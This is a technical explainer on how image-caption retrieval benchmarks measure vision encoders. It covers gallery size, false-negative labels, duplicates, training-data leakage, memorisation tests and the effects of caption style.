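A curve of scores across gallery sizes is more informative than a single score. The researcher keeps the queries fixed and ranks the same correct items against nested galleries of, say, 1,000, 5,000, 25,000 and 100,000 items, each containing the smaller ones. If the queries changed too, a lower score might only mean that the new queries were harder. Koepke and colleagues used fixed queries and nested galleries in several of their tests.

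Plotting Recall@K against gallery size with K fixed shows how well the encoder still retrieves the correct items as closer alternatives are added. A second useful plot sets K to a fixed share of the gallery. Recall@K should then stay roughly level as long as the added items come from the same source. A drop suggests that the new items resemble the correct ones more closely than the old ones did, so the gallery has become denser as well as larger.

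To measure overlap, Koepke and colleagues also tried a fixed radius in place of a fixed number of neighbours. For each query, they used the similarity to its kth nearest fellow query as a threshold, calculated separately for images and captions. They listed the gallery items above each threshold and divided the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. This score remained stable as the ImageNet gallery grew from 1 to 49 images per class. It suits comparisons across galleries of different sizes, but the fixed-k curve is still needed to test fine detail.

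The curves matter most when two vision encoders have similar scores. They may tie at 1,000 captions because both recognise the broad subject, but score differently at 100,000, where the gallery contains many captions about the same subject. Testing only the smaller gallery would make them look equally good.

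## Does a miss mean that the encoder failed?

A larger gallery contains more captions that could outrank the one paired with the image, and some of them will also fit the image. Suppose the four-image gallery gains a fifth picture, another dog on another beach, with the caption "dog by the sea". If the encoder now ranks "dog by the sea" above "dog on beach" for the first beach picture, the benchmark records a miss, although a person would accept either caption. A caption that fits the image but that the benchmark counts as wrong is called a false negative.

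These benchmarks contain false negatives because annotators write captions for one image at a time, and the compilers then treat every other caption in the collection as wrong for that image without checking. COCO's test images and captions make 125 million possible pairs, of which the benchmark lists only 25,000 as correct.

Model-written captions can make this worse, because short ones tend to be generic. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)*, Hu, Misra and van der Maaten (2019) asked people to rate captions by UpDown, a strong captioner at the time, on a scale of 1 to 5. The captions averaged 3.27 for correctness but only 2.20 for detail. One of them, "A couple of zebra standing next to each other", would fit many photographs in COCO. The ratings don't measure how many false negatives the captions caused, and a current captioner that writes a paragraph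 per image may cause fewer.

### Errors that people accept

Hu and colleagues also checked how many recorded errors were real. They ran a retrieval system called SCAN on COCO, with captions as queries, and collected 376 cases in which the top-ranked image was not the one paired with the caption. In 211 of these cases (56.1%), people judged that the caption did describe the retrieved image.

Hu and colleagues dropped the large gallery. For each COCO image, they found the image with the most similar captions, and annotators picked a caption that described the first image but not the second. Two more annotators had to confirm the choice. This gave 54,253 questions with two images each. Because people have checked both images, choosing the other image is a real error. SCAN answered 85.9% correctly, while its Recall@1 among 1,000 images was 54.1%. Much of the difference probably comes from having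 only two candidates, though Hu and colleagues take the higher score as a sign that the new test is more reliable.

In *Crisscrossed Captions*, Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020) kept the large gallery and added labels to it. Rating every possible pair (two images, two captions, or one of each) in COCO's validation and test sets five times would have taken about 4.5 billion judgments, so they chose pairs likely to match. They found pairs of images with similar captions and pairs of captions with similar images, had people rate them, and used the ratings to choose new image-caption pairs. Five people rated each new pair from 0 to 5, and an average of 3 or more counted as correct.

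The new labels raised Recall@K by only 1–3% for several models. This could mean false negatives are rare, or that the search missed most of them. A later project that used a different search supports the second explanation.

### Five models propose, people decide

In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) used 1,261 images and 1,333 captions from COCO's test set as queries and collected the five highest-ranked items from each of five retrieval models. After removing repeats, they had crowd workers judge whether 43,200 image-caption pairs matched, with the options yes, partially yes, mostly no and no. Each batch of 20 pairs included one known match and one random mismatch to catch careless answers.

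The workers accepted 21,995 pairs. Together with the matches from Crisscrossed Captions, these gave an average of 17.9 correct captions per image, where COCO lists 5, and 8.5 correct images per caption, where COCO lists 1. Crisscrossed Captions had included only 23% of the captions that the workers confirmed as correct for an image, and 16% of the images they confirmed as correct for a caption.

Some assigned captions did not describe their images, so ranking them low does not mean that the encoder failed. Chun and colleagues removed 18 captions such as "I am unable to see an image above", which annotators had apparently typed when a picture failed to load.

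The larger counts depend on a generous standard that accepts "partially yes" as correct. For each of the five models, about half of the accepted proposals were only partial matches. People also disagree about whether a caption fits an image. Two people labelled 500 COCO pairs for Weng and colleagues, 400 of them with substituted captions, and gave different answers for 52.

A rough calculation suggests that the assigned captions usually fit better than the others. Suppose an encoder could tell which captions fit an image but had no preference among them. If every image had 17.9 correct captions, five of them assigned, an assigned one would rank first for 5/17.9, or 28%, of the images. Yet BLIP, a model fine-tuned on COCO, ranked an assigned caption first for 82% of the 5,000 test images. A caption written for a particular photograph probably mentions more of its details than one that happens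 to suit it. Recall@1 with COCO's labels is therefore too strict, but it still gives some indication of whether an encoder ranks better-fitting captions higher.

### Scoring all the correct captions

With many correct captions per image, a score can take more than one of them into account. Chun and colleagues recommend mAP@R, short for mean average precision at R, where R is the number of correct items for the query. The researcher looks at the first R places in the ranking. For each place i that holds a correct item, P(i) is the share of correct items among the first i. The score for one query is

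AP@R = (1/R) × Σ P(i)

where the sum runs only over the places with a correct item. Averaging over all queries gives mAP@R. If an image has three correct captions, the first three places might look like this:

| First three captions | Recall@1 | AP@R |
|---|---|---|
| correct, correct, correct | 100% | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.00 |
| correct, wrong, wrong | 100% | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| wrong, correct, correct | 0% | (1/2 + 2/3)/3 = 0.39 |

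Recall@1 is 1 for the second ranking and 0 for the third, while AP@R is slightly higher for the third. When Chun and colleagues asked people to compare ranked lists of images, the participants also preferred lists in which only the first item was wrong to lists in which only the first was right.

The new labels and the new score each change how models rank. Chun and colleagues ranked 25 models by mAP@R on the new labels and by the usual Recall@1 on COCO in batches of 1,000 images. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.47, so roughly a quarter of all pairs of models switched order. When they used Recall@1 with the new labels, tau with the usual ranking was 0.72.

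The largest CLIP model in the comparison, for example, beat PCME, a smaller model trained on COCO, by 64.8% to 61.7% on the usual test, but lost by 28.0% to 37.1% on mAP@R. That loss doesn't mean CLIP's vision encoder is worse, because mAP@R measures whether an encoder places all the fitting captions, including vague ones, above the rest. Recall@1 with complete labels measures whether it can find one fitting caption, which may matter more to someone who wants to know whether an embedding contains the content of an image.

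### Captions that no model proposed

The workers judged only what the five models had proposed, so a fitting caption that none of them ranked in its top five still counts as wrong unless it was already labelled. This favours the proposing models and others like them. Chun and colleagues measured the effect by rebuilding the labels from one model's proposals at a time. The figures below are for captions searching images and give the share of correct items in the first R places, with half credit for partial matches:

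| Model tested | Proposals from PVSE only | Proposals from CLIP only | Proposals from all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVSE | 53.5% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| CLIP | 31.0% | 39.6% | 32.1% |

All five models scored highest on labels built from their own proposals. PVSE, a retrieval model trained on COCO, led CLIP by 22.5 points on labels built from PVSE's proposals and trailed it by 8.3 points on labels built from CLIP's.

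To limit this bias, Chun and colleagues chose models that had different architectures and training data and rarely ranked the same images at the top. They report that the bias shrank as more models contributed, but they measured it as the distance from the scores with all five models, so it had to reach zero at five. Three of the five, including PVSE, were trained to match images and captions only on COCO, and the final labels may still favour models of that kind over CLIP.

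A newer encoder's score could suffer more, since the correct items it retrieves may not be among those that people judged. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026) estimated that, for each of six models, the share of queries with a correct top-ranked item would have dropped by 6 to 23 points if nobody had judged the items that only that model retrieved.

### How many misses are real?

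Beňová and colleagues avoided this problem for their own six models by judging the ten highest-ranked items from every one of them. They used 100 images and 100 captions as queries on each of two collections. One was COCO. The other was SVO-Probes, whose captions describe simple actions, such as a person walking towards a motorcycle, and usually have few assigned images. People judged the results on SVO-Probes, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 judged those on COCO. For three of the encoders, the top-ranked caption for an image counted as correct this often:

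| Encoder | SVO-Probes, benchmark labels | SVO-Probes, people | COCO, benchmark labels | COCO, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8% | 54% | 57% | 74% |
| SigLIP 2 | 21% | 78% | 67% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 16% | 90% | 69% | 93% |

Most of the recorded misses on SVO-Probes were acceptable matches that the benchmark's labels didn't count. Across all six models and both retrieval directions, people accepted the top-ranked item for 54% to 90% of queries, while the labels marked it correct for 6% to 21%. The top-ranked item was wrong for the other 10% to 46% of queries, but either the vision encoder or the text side could have caused those errors.

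False negatives can also hide differences between encoders. SigLIP 2 and the Qwen model are almost level on COCO by the benchmark's labels, but the Qwen model is 15 points ahead by o3's labels. Each of these figures has a margin of error of 5 to 10 points, and the Qwen model was probably trained on COCO, so the size of its lead is uncertain. On SVO-Probes, one person labelled the Qwen model's captions, while three people voted on the other two models' captions.

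Researchers increasingly use models instead of people to judge retrieved results. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports many false negatives in NegBench, a benchmark of queries that exclude something, and attributes them to automatic labelling. Instead of relying on the labels, the paper has a multimodal model answer questions about each retrieved image.

Such judges also make errors. Beňová and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On SVO-Probes, kappa was 0.57 to 0.61 between o3 and individual annotators, and 0.64 to 0.68 between annotators. On a sample of 709 COCO pairs, o3 rejected about a third of those that a person had accepted. The COCO column of the table therefore probably still includes some false negatives.

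### When correct captions lower the overlap

Extra correct captions lower Recall@K only if the benchmark labels them as wrong, but they can lower mutual k-NN overlap even when the labels are complete. Koepke and colleagues tested this with CycleReward, a collection that has 11 generated captions for each real photograph. They again compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama, starting with one caption per photograph and gradually adding the others. They counted any retrieved caption of a retrieved photograph as a shared neighbour, but with k = 10, the overlap still fell from 0.110 to 0.008.

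For example, if the query is one caption of a photograph of a dog, its ten nearest captions may be the ten other captions of the same photograph. But the photograph can't be its own neighbour, so its ten nearest images all show something else. The two lists then have nothing in common, even if both models have found the best possible neighbours.

The measure is at fault, because adding captions doesn't change what DINOv2 outputs for a photograph. CKA, which compares all pairwise similarities instead of short lists, stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 throughout. The overlap also fell when Koepke and colleagues used Wikipedia images with up to five captions written by people, so the effect isn't limited to generated text.

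To fix this, they use the same fixed radius that they used for growing galleries. They set it with one caption per photograph, so the ten sibling captions can't push other captions off the list. They also replace each caption with its photograph and count that photograph once.

Suppose the captions within the radius are the dog photograph's ten other captions, two captions of photograph B and one of photograph C. The list becomes dog, B, C. If the image side gives dog, B, D, the lists share two of the four photographs that appear on either, and the score is 0.5. With this method, which Koepke and colleagues call variable k, the overlap stayed stable as they added captions. But the dog photograph now counts as its own neighbour on both sides, and this match raises the score, especially when the lists are short.

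### Labelling every pair

The most thorough protection against false negatives is to label every item in the gallery for every query. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) does this in its CapRetrieval benchmark. GPT-4o wrote 3,024 short captions for images from personal phone albums, and people reviewed the captions. The 404 queries are short phrases such as "purple flower", and each query-caption pair has a label of 0, 1 or 2 for no, weak or strong relevance. Of the roughly 1.2 million pairs, 4,683 are relevant, or nearly 12 per query.

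When every relevant caption is labelled, ranking one of them low is a real error. The best existing text encoder scored 86.6 out of 100 on NDCG@10, and a small encoder fine-tuned on similar captions scored 91.8. People scored 97.8 on a tenth of the queries. For the query "purple flower", one encoder returned captions about purple butterflies. Matching that query to a caption about lavender requires information about lavender's colour.

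CapRetrieval tests only text retrieval. The encoders never receive the images, so the results can't measure a vision encoder, and a mistake by GPT-4o doesn't affect the score. The results do show that a text encoder can fail on simple phrases even when the right caption is among the candidates. In a test that ranks captions for images, the same weakness would look like a failure of the vision encoder.

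Labeling every possible image-caption pair in a benchmark would be expensive. Chun and colleagues estimated that judging five proposals from each of five models for every COCO test query, 750,000 pairs in total, would cost almost $60,000, or about 8 cents per pair. At that rate, labeling a benchmark with as many pairs as CapRetrieval would cost about $100,000, and labeling all 125 million pairs in COCO's test set would cost about $10 million. Beňová and colleagues paid about $6 for o3 to label 6,554 pairs, which would put the COCO total at roughly $115,000, though the labels would include o3's errors.

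A researcher can compare two vision encoders without complete labels. For each of 500 images, the researcher collects the top-ranked caption from each encoder and has people judge whether it fits the image, without telling them which encoder retrieved it. Judging these pairs, at most 1,000, costs about $80 at the crowd workers' rate. Because people judge every top-ranked caption, neither encoder loses points for retrieving a correct caption that the benchmark doesn't list.

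## Do duplicates and leaked answers inflate the score?

Repetition in the data can distort a score even when the labels are complete. Duplicate photographs or sentences in the gallery usually lower Recall@K, although they can raise neighbour overlap. The score tends to rise if the encoder trained on the test pairs or if the query is part of the evidence used to rank it.

### Near-duplicate images

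Suppose the four-image gallery gains a second copy of the beach photograph, cropped by a few pixels. The caption "dog on beach" now has two equally good answers, but the benchmark accepts only the original. An encoder that can't tell the two apart will rank the original first about half the time. With m unlabelled copies,

P(original ranks first) = 1 / (m + 1)

so near-duplicates lower Recall@1. At a larger K the problem disappears, because the original and its copies all fit into the top K.

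Mutual k-NN overlap often moves the other way. For almost any vision encoder, the nearest neighbour of the beach photograph is now its own copy. If the copy has a similar caption, it will be a near neighbour in the text model too, so the two models match on it even if they share no finer structure. If the copy comes from another web page and has an unrelated caption, it is a near neighbour only in the vision encoder, and the overlap falls.

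Koepke and colleagues therefore removed duplicates before they enlarged their galleries. They gave each image a fingerprint, known as a perceptual hash, in four steps:

1. Convert the image to greyscale and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine.
3. Keep the 64 coarsest patterns, and write 1 for each whose strength is above their median and 0 for the rest.
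4. Treat two images as duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most 2 of the 64 positions, and keep only the first.

This cut the Wikipedia pool from 3.6 million images to 2.5 million and the LAION pool from 20 million to 17.9 million. In the Wikipedia pool, 2,847 images matched one of the 1,024 query images.

Most of the matches Koepke and colleagues found at 1 million and 15 million items were near-duplicates that the hash had missed, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels. At k = 1, the overlap in the largest gallery was 0.001, or about one match among 1,024 queries, so a single missed copy could account for the whole score. The real agreement on close neighbours is probably lower than the published figure, which strengthens their case against fine-grained convergence.

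A looser rule would catch more copies but also remove pictures that are merely similar. *GPIC* (2026), a large image collection for training image generators, uses two thresholds for this reason. It removes all clusters of images with a similarity of at least 0.9625, but between 0.9 and 0.9625 it removes only clusters of five or more.

Deduplication can also remove the pairs that a test of fine detail needs. A greyscale hash ignores colour, so it might treat studio photographs of a red bus and a blue bus of the same model as duplicates. Using similarity scores from the encoder under test would be worse, because that would remove the pictures this encoder confuses and so raise its score. It's safer to use a method independent of all the encoders being compared and to check a sample of the pairs it removes.

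### Identical captions

Identical captions have identical embeddings, so any given image is equally similar to each of them. If two bus photographs both have the caption "red bus", each photograph's correct caption ties with a copy that is counted as wrong. When the two tie for the highest similarity, the score depends on how the code handles ties. The correct caption ranks first if the code counts only captions with strictly higher similarity. If the code also counts ties, it ranks second, which is a miss under Recall@1.

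Averaging over random orders of the tied captions removes this accident. If g captions score higher than the correct one, and m captions (including the correct one) share its score, then

P(correct caption in top K) = (K − g) / m

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. A correct caption that ties for first place with four copies gets a Recall@1 of 20%. But the encoder has made no mistake, so a better solution is to accept any caption with the same text.

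When captions are the queries and several photographs share a caption, only one of those photographs can rank first. Recall@1 therefore can't exceed the number of distinct captions divided by the number of images. In self-retrieval, for example, a captioner that writes 80 distinct captions for 100 images can score at most 80%, however good the vision encoder is.

Captions from the web repeat often enough to matter. After removing duplicate images, Koepke and colleagues found that 5.2% of the Wikipedia pairs and 5.8% of the LAION pairs shared a caption with another pair. "Coat of arms" appeared 2,716 times in the Wikipedia pool, and "Patent Drawing" 10,027 times in the LAION pool. They kept one pair for each caption, because identical texts allow matches that have nothing to do with the images. Ties can also lower the overlap. The ten nearest captions to "coat of arms" would be an arbitrary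 ten out of more than 2,700, and the vision encoder's ten would be unlikely to be the same ones. The researchers removed only exact matches, so a caption with an extra full stop would have stayed in.

Early captioners also repeated captions. The best caption from the generator in *Show and Tell* was already in the training set 80% of the time, which the paper attributes to the small amount of training data. About half of the generator's 15 best candidates for an image were new. Mostafazadeh, Misra and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Natural Questions About an Image*, cite the 80% as a sign that reusing training captions can work well. But the 80% measures copying from the training set, and a captioner could copy a different sentence for every test image without repeating any. The 62% of unique captions that Liu and colleagues reported in 2018 is more relevant to a retrieval test.

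Recent figures are lower but measure other things. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports about 3% repetition in video captions from a model trained on Facebook and Instagram videos. The captions improved retrieval compared with users' own captions but lowered video classification accuracy, and the paper gives repetitive phrasing as the suspected cause. Rewriting the captions with a language model removed the repetition. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), which has model-written descriptions of time series, 2.3% of cases were near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

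Such a percentage can mislead when it refers to pairs. If 2.3% of all pairs in a gallery of 1,000 captions were near-duplicates, each caption would have about 23 of them. Neither figure measures how often a current captioner gives two photographs the same sentence, which will vary with the prompt and the images. Counting the distinct captions in a gallery takes one line of code, so there is little reason to rely on a figure from elsewhere.

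Repetition can also make a result look more certain than it is. The five captions of a COCO image describe the same scene, so they aren't five independent trials. Vo and colleagues therefore computed their margins of error by resampling whole images. In artificial data where an image's captions always succeeded or failed together, this made the margins more than twice as wide as resampling single captions did. The expected factor is √5, or about 2.2, because five captions that always agree count as only one observation.

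### Test pairs in the training data

If a test pair was in the training data, its high similarity may partly reflect that training, and the score will overstate how well the encoder handles new images. The average effect is easy to estimate:

inflation = share of test pairs seen in training × average gain on those pairs

If 3% of the test pairs were in an encoder's training data, and this raises its score on those pairs by 20 points, its overall score rises by 0.6 points. That increase can't explain a high score, but it could determine which of two similar encoders scores higher.

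OpenAI searched CLIP's training data for test images in 2021 and reported little overlap and almost no effect on accuracy. That check concerned classification, where memorising an image's caption helps less than it would in caption retrieval. Any trained scoring model, including the judge in a self-retrieval test, needs the same check. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) audits models that grade captions and lists the duplicated samples in their training and evaluation sets under an exact and a relaxed matching rule.

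Comparing scores on the overlapping test pairs with scores on the rest can overstate the effect of the overlap, because the overlapping pairs may be easier for other reasons. For example, pictures that appear in many places online may show unusually familiar subjects. A fairer comparison uses a second model trained on the same kind of data but not on these particular pairs.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the pair

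Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, built such a comparison. It relies on the fact that a caption rarely mentions everything in its image. Suppose the training photograph for "dog on beach" also shows a kite, a bucket and an umbrella. If a model connects that caption with all three, it may have memorised the photograph, or it may have learned that beach pictures often contain these things. The test separates the two explanations as follows:

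1. Draw two random sets of image-caption pairs, A and B, with no pair in common, and train one dual encoder on each.
2. Collect a third, "public" set of images that is in neither A nor B, and embed it with both models.
3. Take a pair from A and embed its caption with both models.
4. For each model, find the k public images nearest to the caption.
5. Use an object detector to list the objects in the original image and in the retrieved ones.
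6. Compare how many of the original's objects each model's results contain.

Both models have learned what beach pictures usually contain, so a general association should help them equally. Only A contains this photograph. If, over many captions, the results from the model trained on A contain more of the objects in each caption's photograph than the other model's results do, the extra objects are evidence of memorisation. The detector makes mistakes, but it wasn't trained with either model, so its mistakes shouldn't favour either one.

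The comparison uses precision, the share of objects in the retrieved images that also appear in the original, and recall, the share of the original's objects that appear in the retrieved images. Suppose the original contains four objects. If the first model's results contain a dog, a kite, a bucket and a boat, and three of these are in the original, precision and recall are both 0.75. If the other model's results contain a dog, a boat, a ball and a surfboard, and only one of these is in the original, both are 0.25.

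To summarise a whole training set, Jayaraman and colleagues define the population precision gap as

PPG = (pairs where the first model has higher precision − pairs where the second does) / all pairs in A

and define a recall gap in the same way. Without memorisation the wins and losses should cancel out, giving a gap of about zero. A gap of 9% doesn't mean that the model memorised 9% of the pairs, only that its wins exceed its losses by that share.

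CLIP-style models trained on up to 50 million pairs memorised less as the training set grew, but memorisation was still detectable with the largest set. With 10 million pairs, the precision gap was 9.1% and the recall gap 9.2%. Memorisation also varied between pairs. For the ten pairs whose captions lay closest to a public image, the gap in precision or recall could exceed 0.3.

Longer training increased both ImageNet accuracy and memorisation, so a better score doesn't rule memorisation out. The most effective remedy was to hide some caption tokens during training. Hiding 30% of them reduced the precision gap from 9.1% to 3.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%.

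These results weaken an argument for trusting high retrieval scores. The text encoder can supply facts that a training image's caption leaves out, such as the kite and the bucket, because training has pulled the caption's embedding towards the photograph's. It can't do this for a new image. A high score on memorised pairs may therefore be partly due to the text encoder as well as the vision encoder.

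The test doesn't measure how much Recall@K rises. It also requires access to the training data and a second model trained on a separate part of it, so it can't be applied directly to a model that someone else has released. *Captured by Captions* (2025) adds that the test counts only objects, not spatial relationships or visual patterns, and that a public set resembling the training data may not exist. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues later found ways to estimate the general associations without training a second model. By their measure, released open-source models typically memorise less overall than similar models trained on a subset of the data.

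Encoders trained without captions can memorise images too. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) used the edge of a training image as the query and again compared two models. Given a crop of the water around an animal, the model that hadn't seen the image placed the crop near things often found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines. A model that has memorised the image can identify the animal that was cropped out. Larger models memorised more. Removing only the test captions from an encoder's training data would therefore not be enough, since the encoder can memorise the images without them.

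### When the query is part of the evidence

Some retrieval systems compare a query with an image's existing captions as well as with the image. In Vo and colleagues, the captions serve as evidence about the image. The method averages the embeddings of an image's captions into one vector c, scaled to length 1. For an image vector v and a caption vector t, also of length 1, the score is

score = v · t + β (c · t)

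where β sets the weight of the captions. A fuller version adds a residual r, which is what remains of the image vector after removing the part that points along c:

score = v · t + β (c · t) + γ (r · t)

The idea was that r might represent content that the captions leave out.

On COCO, the query caption is normally one of the image's own five. If it stays in the average, the method partly compares it with itself. Suppose any two captions of an image have a cosine of 0.5. The query's cosine is then 0.77 with the average of all five captions, but 0.63 with the average of the other four. The leak therefore raises the correct match's score by 0.14 without changing the scores of the wrong ones. In the four-image example, a difference of 0.01 was enough to change the winner.

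The natural fix is to leave the query out of the average when scoring it against its own image, while still averaging all five captions for every wrong match. With this leave-one-out rule, the residual seemed very valuable. Across six encoders, adding it raised image-to-text Recall@1 on COCO by 5.3 to 8.1 points over the version with captions, rather than over the plain encoder.

But the rule treats the correct match differently in two ways. Its average contains four captions and not five, and the missing one is always the query. Vo and colleagues separated these differences with two further rules. One drops a random caption from every wrong match, so that all averages contain four. The other, the fixed index, holds out the caption in the same position for every image, for example the third. The held-out captions are the queries, the other four are the evidence, and the result is an average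 over all five positions. The lead of the fuller score shrank with each rule:

| Rule | Six encoders | DataComp encoder only |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 5.3 to 8.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Leave-one-out, equal numbers of captions | 2.6 to 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Fixed index | at most 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

Equalising the number of captions cut the DataComp encoder's apparent gain by 3.5 points, and no longer singling out the query cut it by another 3.9. Each change therefore accounts for about half of the 7.4-point drop.

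The number of captions matters because averages of different sizes behave differently. If a vector has the same cosine a with each of K captions, and the captions have a cosine of ρ with one another, its cosine with their average is

a × √(K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, this is 1.26a for four captions and 1.29a for five. The difference is only about 2%, but it always separates the correct match from the wrong ones, so a scorer with adjustable weights can exploit it.

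Removing the query from the evidence has a separate effect on the residual r. Because r is constructed at right angles to the average of the captions in the evidence, its similarities to those captions average exactly zero. This constraint doesn't apply to a caption outside the evidence. When the query was left out, its average similarity to r was 0.009 for SigLIP and up to 0.034 for other encoders. Tuning magnified these small values. For SigLIP, the best weight γ was 4.2 under leave-one-out, compared with 0.6 under the fixed index. At a weight of 4.2, the similarity of 0.009 gives the correct match an advantage of about 0.04.

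Leave-one-out also made the simpler score look worse than it was. For SigLIP on COCO, image-to-text Recall@1 changed as follows compared with the plain encoder:

| Rule | Captions added | Captions and residual added |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1.9 points | +4.6 points |
| Fixed index | +2.6 points | +3.0 points |

The rows use different versions of Recall@1, with five correct captions per image in the first and one in the second, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Under leave-one-out, captions alone appear to hurt results and adding the residual appears to reverse the loss, whereas under the fixed index, captions help and the residual adds almost nothing.

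The algebra leads to the same conclusion. Because r is built only from v and c, its similarity to a caption is

r · t = (v · t − s (c · t)) / √(1 − s²), with s = v · c

When we rank many captions against one image, s is the same for every caption. Adding the residual then only changes how much weight the captions get relative to the image, so it can't reveal visual content that the other two terms miss.

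The fixed index is also more practical because a researcher can build it before any query arrives, as a real search system must, whereas leave-one-out requires knowing which match is correct. Averaging over all five positions still matters because the standard Flickr30K file lists each image's longest caption first, and longer captions are easier to match.

Under the fixed index, adding captions without the residual still improved text-to-image Recall@1 on COCO by 4.9 to 12.0 points across the six encoders. This is a real improvement for a search system, although its size depends heavily on who wrote the captions. It isn't evidence of better vision, because the encoders were frozen and their image embeddings didn't change.

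## How much does the wording of the captions matter?

Correcting the leak left a real gain in the experiments of Vo and colleagues, but its size depended on who had written the captions they added to each candidate image. Text-to-image Recall@1 rose as follows:

| Who wrote the added captions | Captions per image | Gain in Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| The annotators who wrote the queries | 4 | 3.4 to 16.8 points |
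| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a captioner | 4 | 1.9 to 7.2 points |
| People in a different annotation project | 1 | at most 1 point |

All three kinds of caption describe the same pictures, but people who follow the same instructions tend to mention the same things in similar words, which makes their captions easy to match with one another. Vo and colleagues tested this with GTE-large, a text encoder that never received the images. It compared each query with the four other human captions of every candidate and found the right picture for 54.7% of COCO queries. SigLIP, which used the images, found it for 54.6%. Even adding BM25, an old formula based on shared words, raised SigLIP's score to 60.2%.

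The last row of the table exaggerates the effect of the source, because those images had one added text each instead of four. In a separate test with captions written by the same annotators as the queries, a single added caption gave three SigLIP encoders no gain either. The first two rows are a fairer comparison. On COCO, the captioner's text gave 42% to 59% of the gain from the human captions. Style may not explain the whole difference, since a small captioner also makes mistakes and leaves things out.

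### One captioner for training and testing

A dual encoder trained on one captioner's text probably learns which details that captioner usually mentions and how it phrases them. If the same captioner also writes the captions in the test gallery, the encoder may score higher than it would with another writer's descriptions of the same images.

Some popular benchmarks come close to this situation. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareGPT4V, a training collection of 1.2 million images. Its makers trained a captioner on descriptions of some of the images by OpenAI's GPT-4V, then used it to caption the rest. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long texts, was trained on this collection. Researchers often test such models on Urban1k, whose captions come from GPT-4V itself. The paper prints a sample caption from each collection, and both begin "This image captures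 a".

*β-CLIP* (2025) presents another dual encoder trained on the same data as Long-CLIP. The model reached a text-to-image Recall@1 of 91.8% on Urban1k but only 65.1% on DCI, where people wrote the captions. The familiar caption style may have helped on Urban1k, but Urban1k has 1,000 images and DCI nearly 8,000, so the difference in gallery size could account for much of the gap. *β-CLIP* also reports results on 1,000 held-out ShareGPT4V captions and calls that test "in-distribution", so those results may not carry over to other kinds of captions.

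A direct test needs two captioners, A and B, that both describe the same training images and the same test images. The researcher trains one encoder on each set of captions and tests both encoders on both galleries. If AB stands for the score after training on A's captions and testing on B's, then

benefit of a matching captioner = ½ [(AA + BB) − (AB + BA)]

If the scores are 80% for AA, 78% for BB, 72% for AB and 74% for BA, the matched pairs average 79% and the mismatched pairs 73%, so the benefit of matching is 6 points. If A writes more distinctive test captions, AA and BA both rise and the effect cancels out. The same precaution applies to an encoder such as DINOv2, which was trained without captions, because its projector was trained on them.

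The length of the training captions can also help an encoder more on one test than on another. The rewritten captions of Stone and colleagues, for example, helped greatly with DOCCI's long descriptions, but when used alone they did not help with COCO's short ones.

### More detail in the captions

Adding about one word to the average caption can change a score noticeably. Hendriksen and colleagues compared COCO and Flickr30k with versions whose captions contain additional details from the images, which made the average caption 0.9 words longer on COCO and 1.3 on Flickr30k. CLIP's image-to-text Recall@1 on COCO rose from 50.1% to 55.2%, although the images and both encoders were the same. Across nine models and both datasets, Recall@1 rose by an average of 6% for image-to-text retrieval and 16% for text-to-image retrieval, relative to the original scores.

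Some of these figures should be treated with caution. GroupViT's image-to-text results on the two versions of COCO are identical to two decimals at every cutoff, which looks more like a copying error than a lack of effect. The text-to-image scores are also surprisingly low. CLIP found the right Flickr30k image for 19.3% of captions, while the six encoders that Vo and colleagues tested on that dataset did so for 61% to 75%. The direction in which the scores changed is therefore more credible than the scores themselves.

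Isolating the effect of length requires long and short captions for the same images. Herbst and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-8B to summarize DOCCI captions at about 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of their original length. The shortest summaries had about 14 words, close to the length of a COCO caption. Shortening the captions lowered overlap but left the models in largely the same order, so overlap scores from different caption sets are hard to compare, while comparisons within one set are safer.

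The set of captions can still affect a broader conclusion. For the 21 language models of Herbst and colleagues, the correlation between overlap with DINOv3 and the MMLU score depended on the captions:

| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| DOCCI, full length | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to 10% | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| CC3M, short model-written captions | 0.26 |

The link was not significant on CC3M but fairly strong on DOCCI. Herbst and colleagues favour the explanation that DOCCI's captions are cleaner and more informative, which is plausible, but the images differ between the collections too. Caption length is not the main reason, since the correlation persisted when the DOCCI captions were shortened to a tenth of their length. With 21 models, the correlations are also imprecise, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about −0.2 to 0.6 for CC3M and from 0.3 to 0.85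 for DOCCI. The result also depends on the exam. On DOCCI, the correlation was 0.73 with ARC, a science exam, but was not significant with GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems.

Koepke and colleagues had Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models by CKA and by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the rank correlation between two models' pairwise distances. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that length, it was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision encoders by CKA, and 51% to 58% by RSA.

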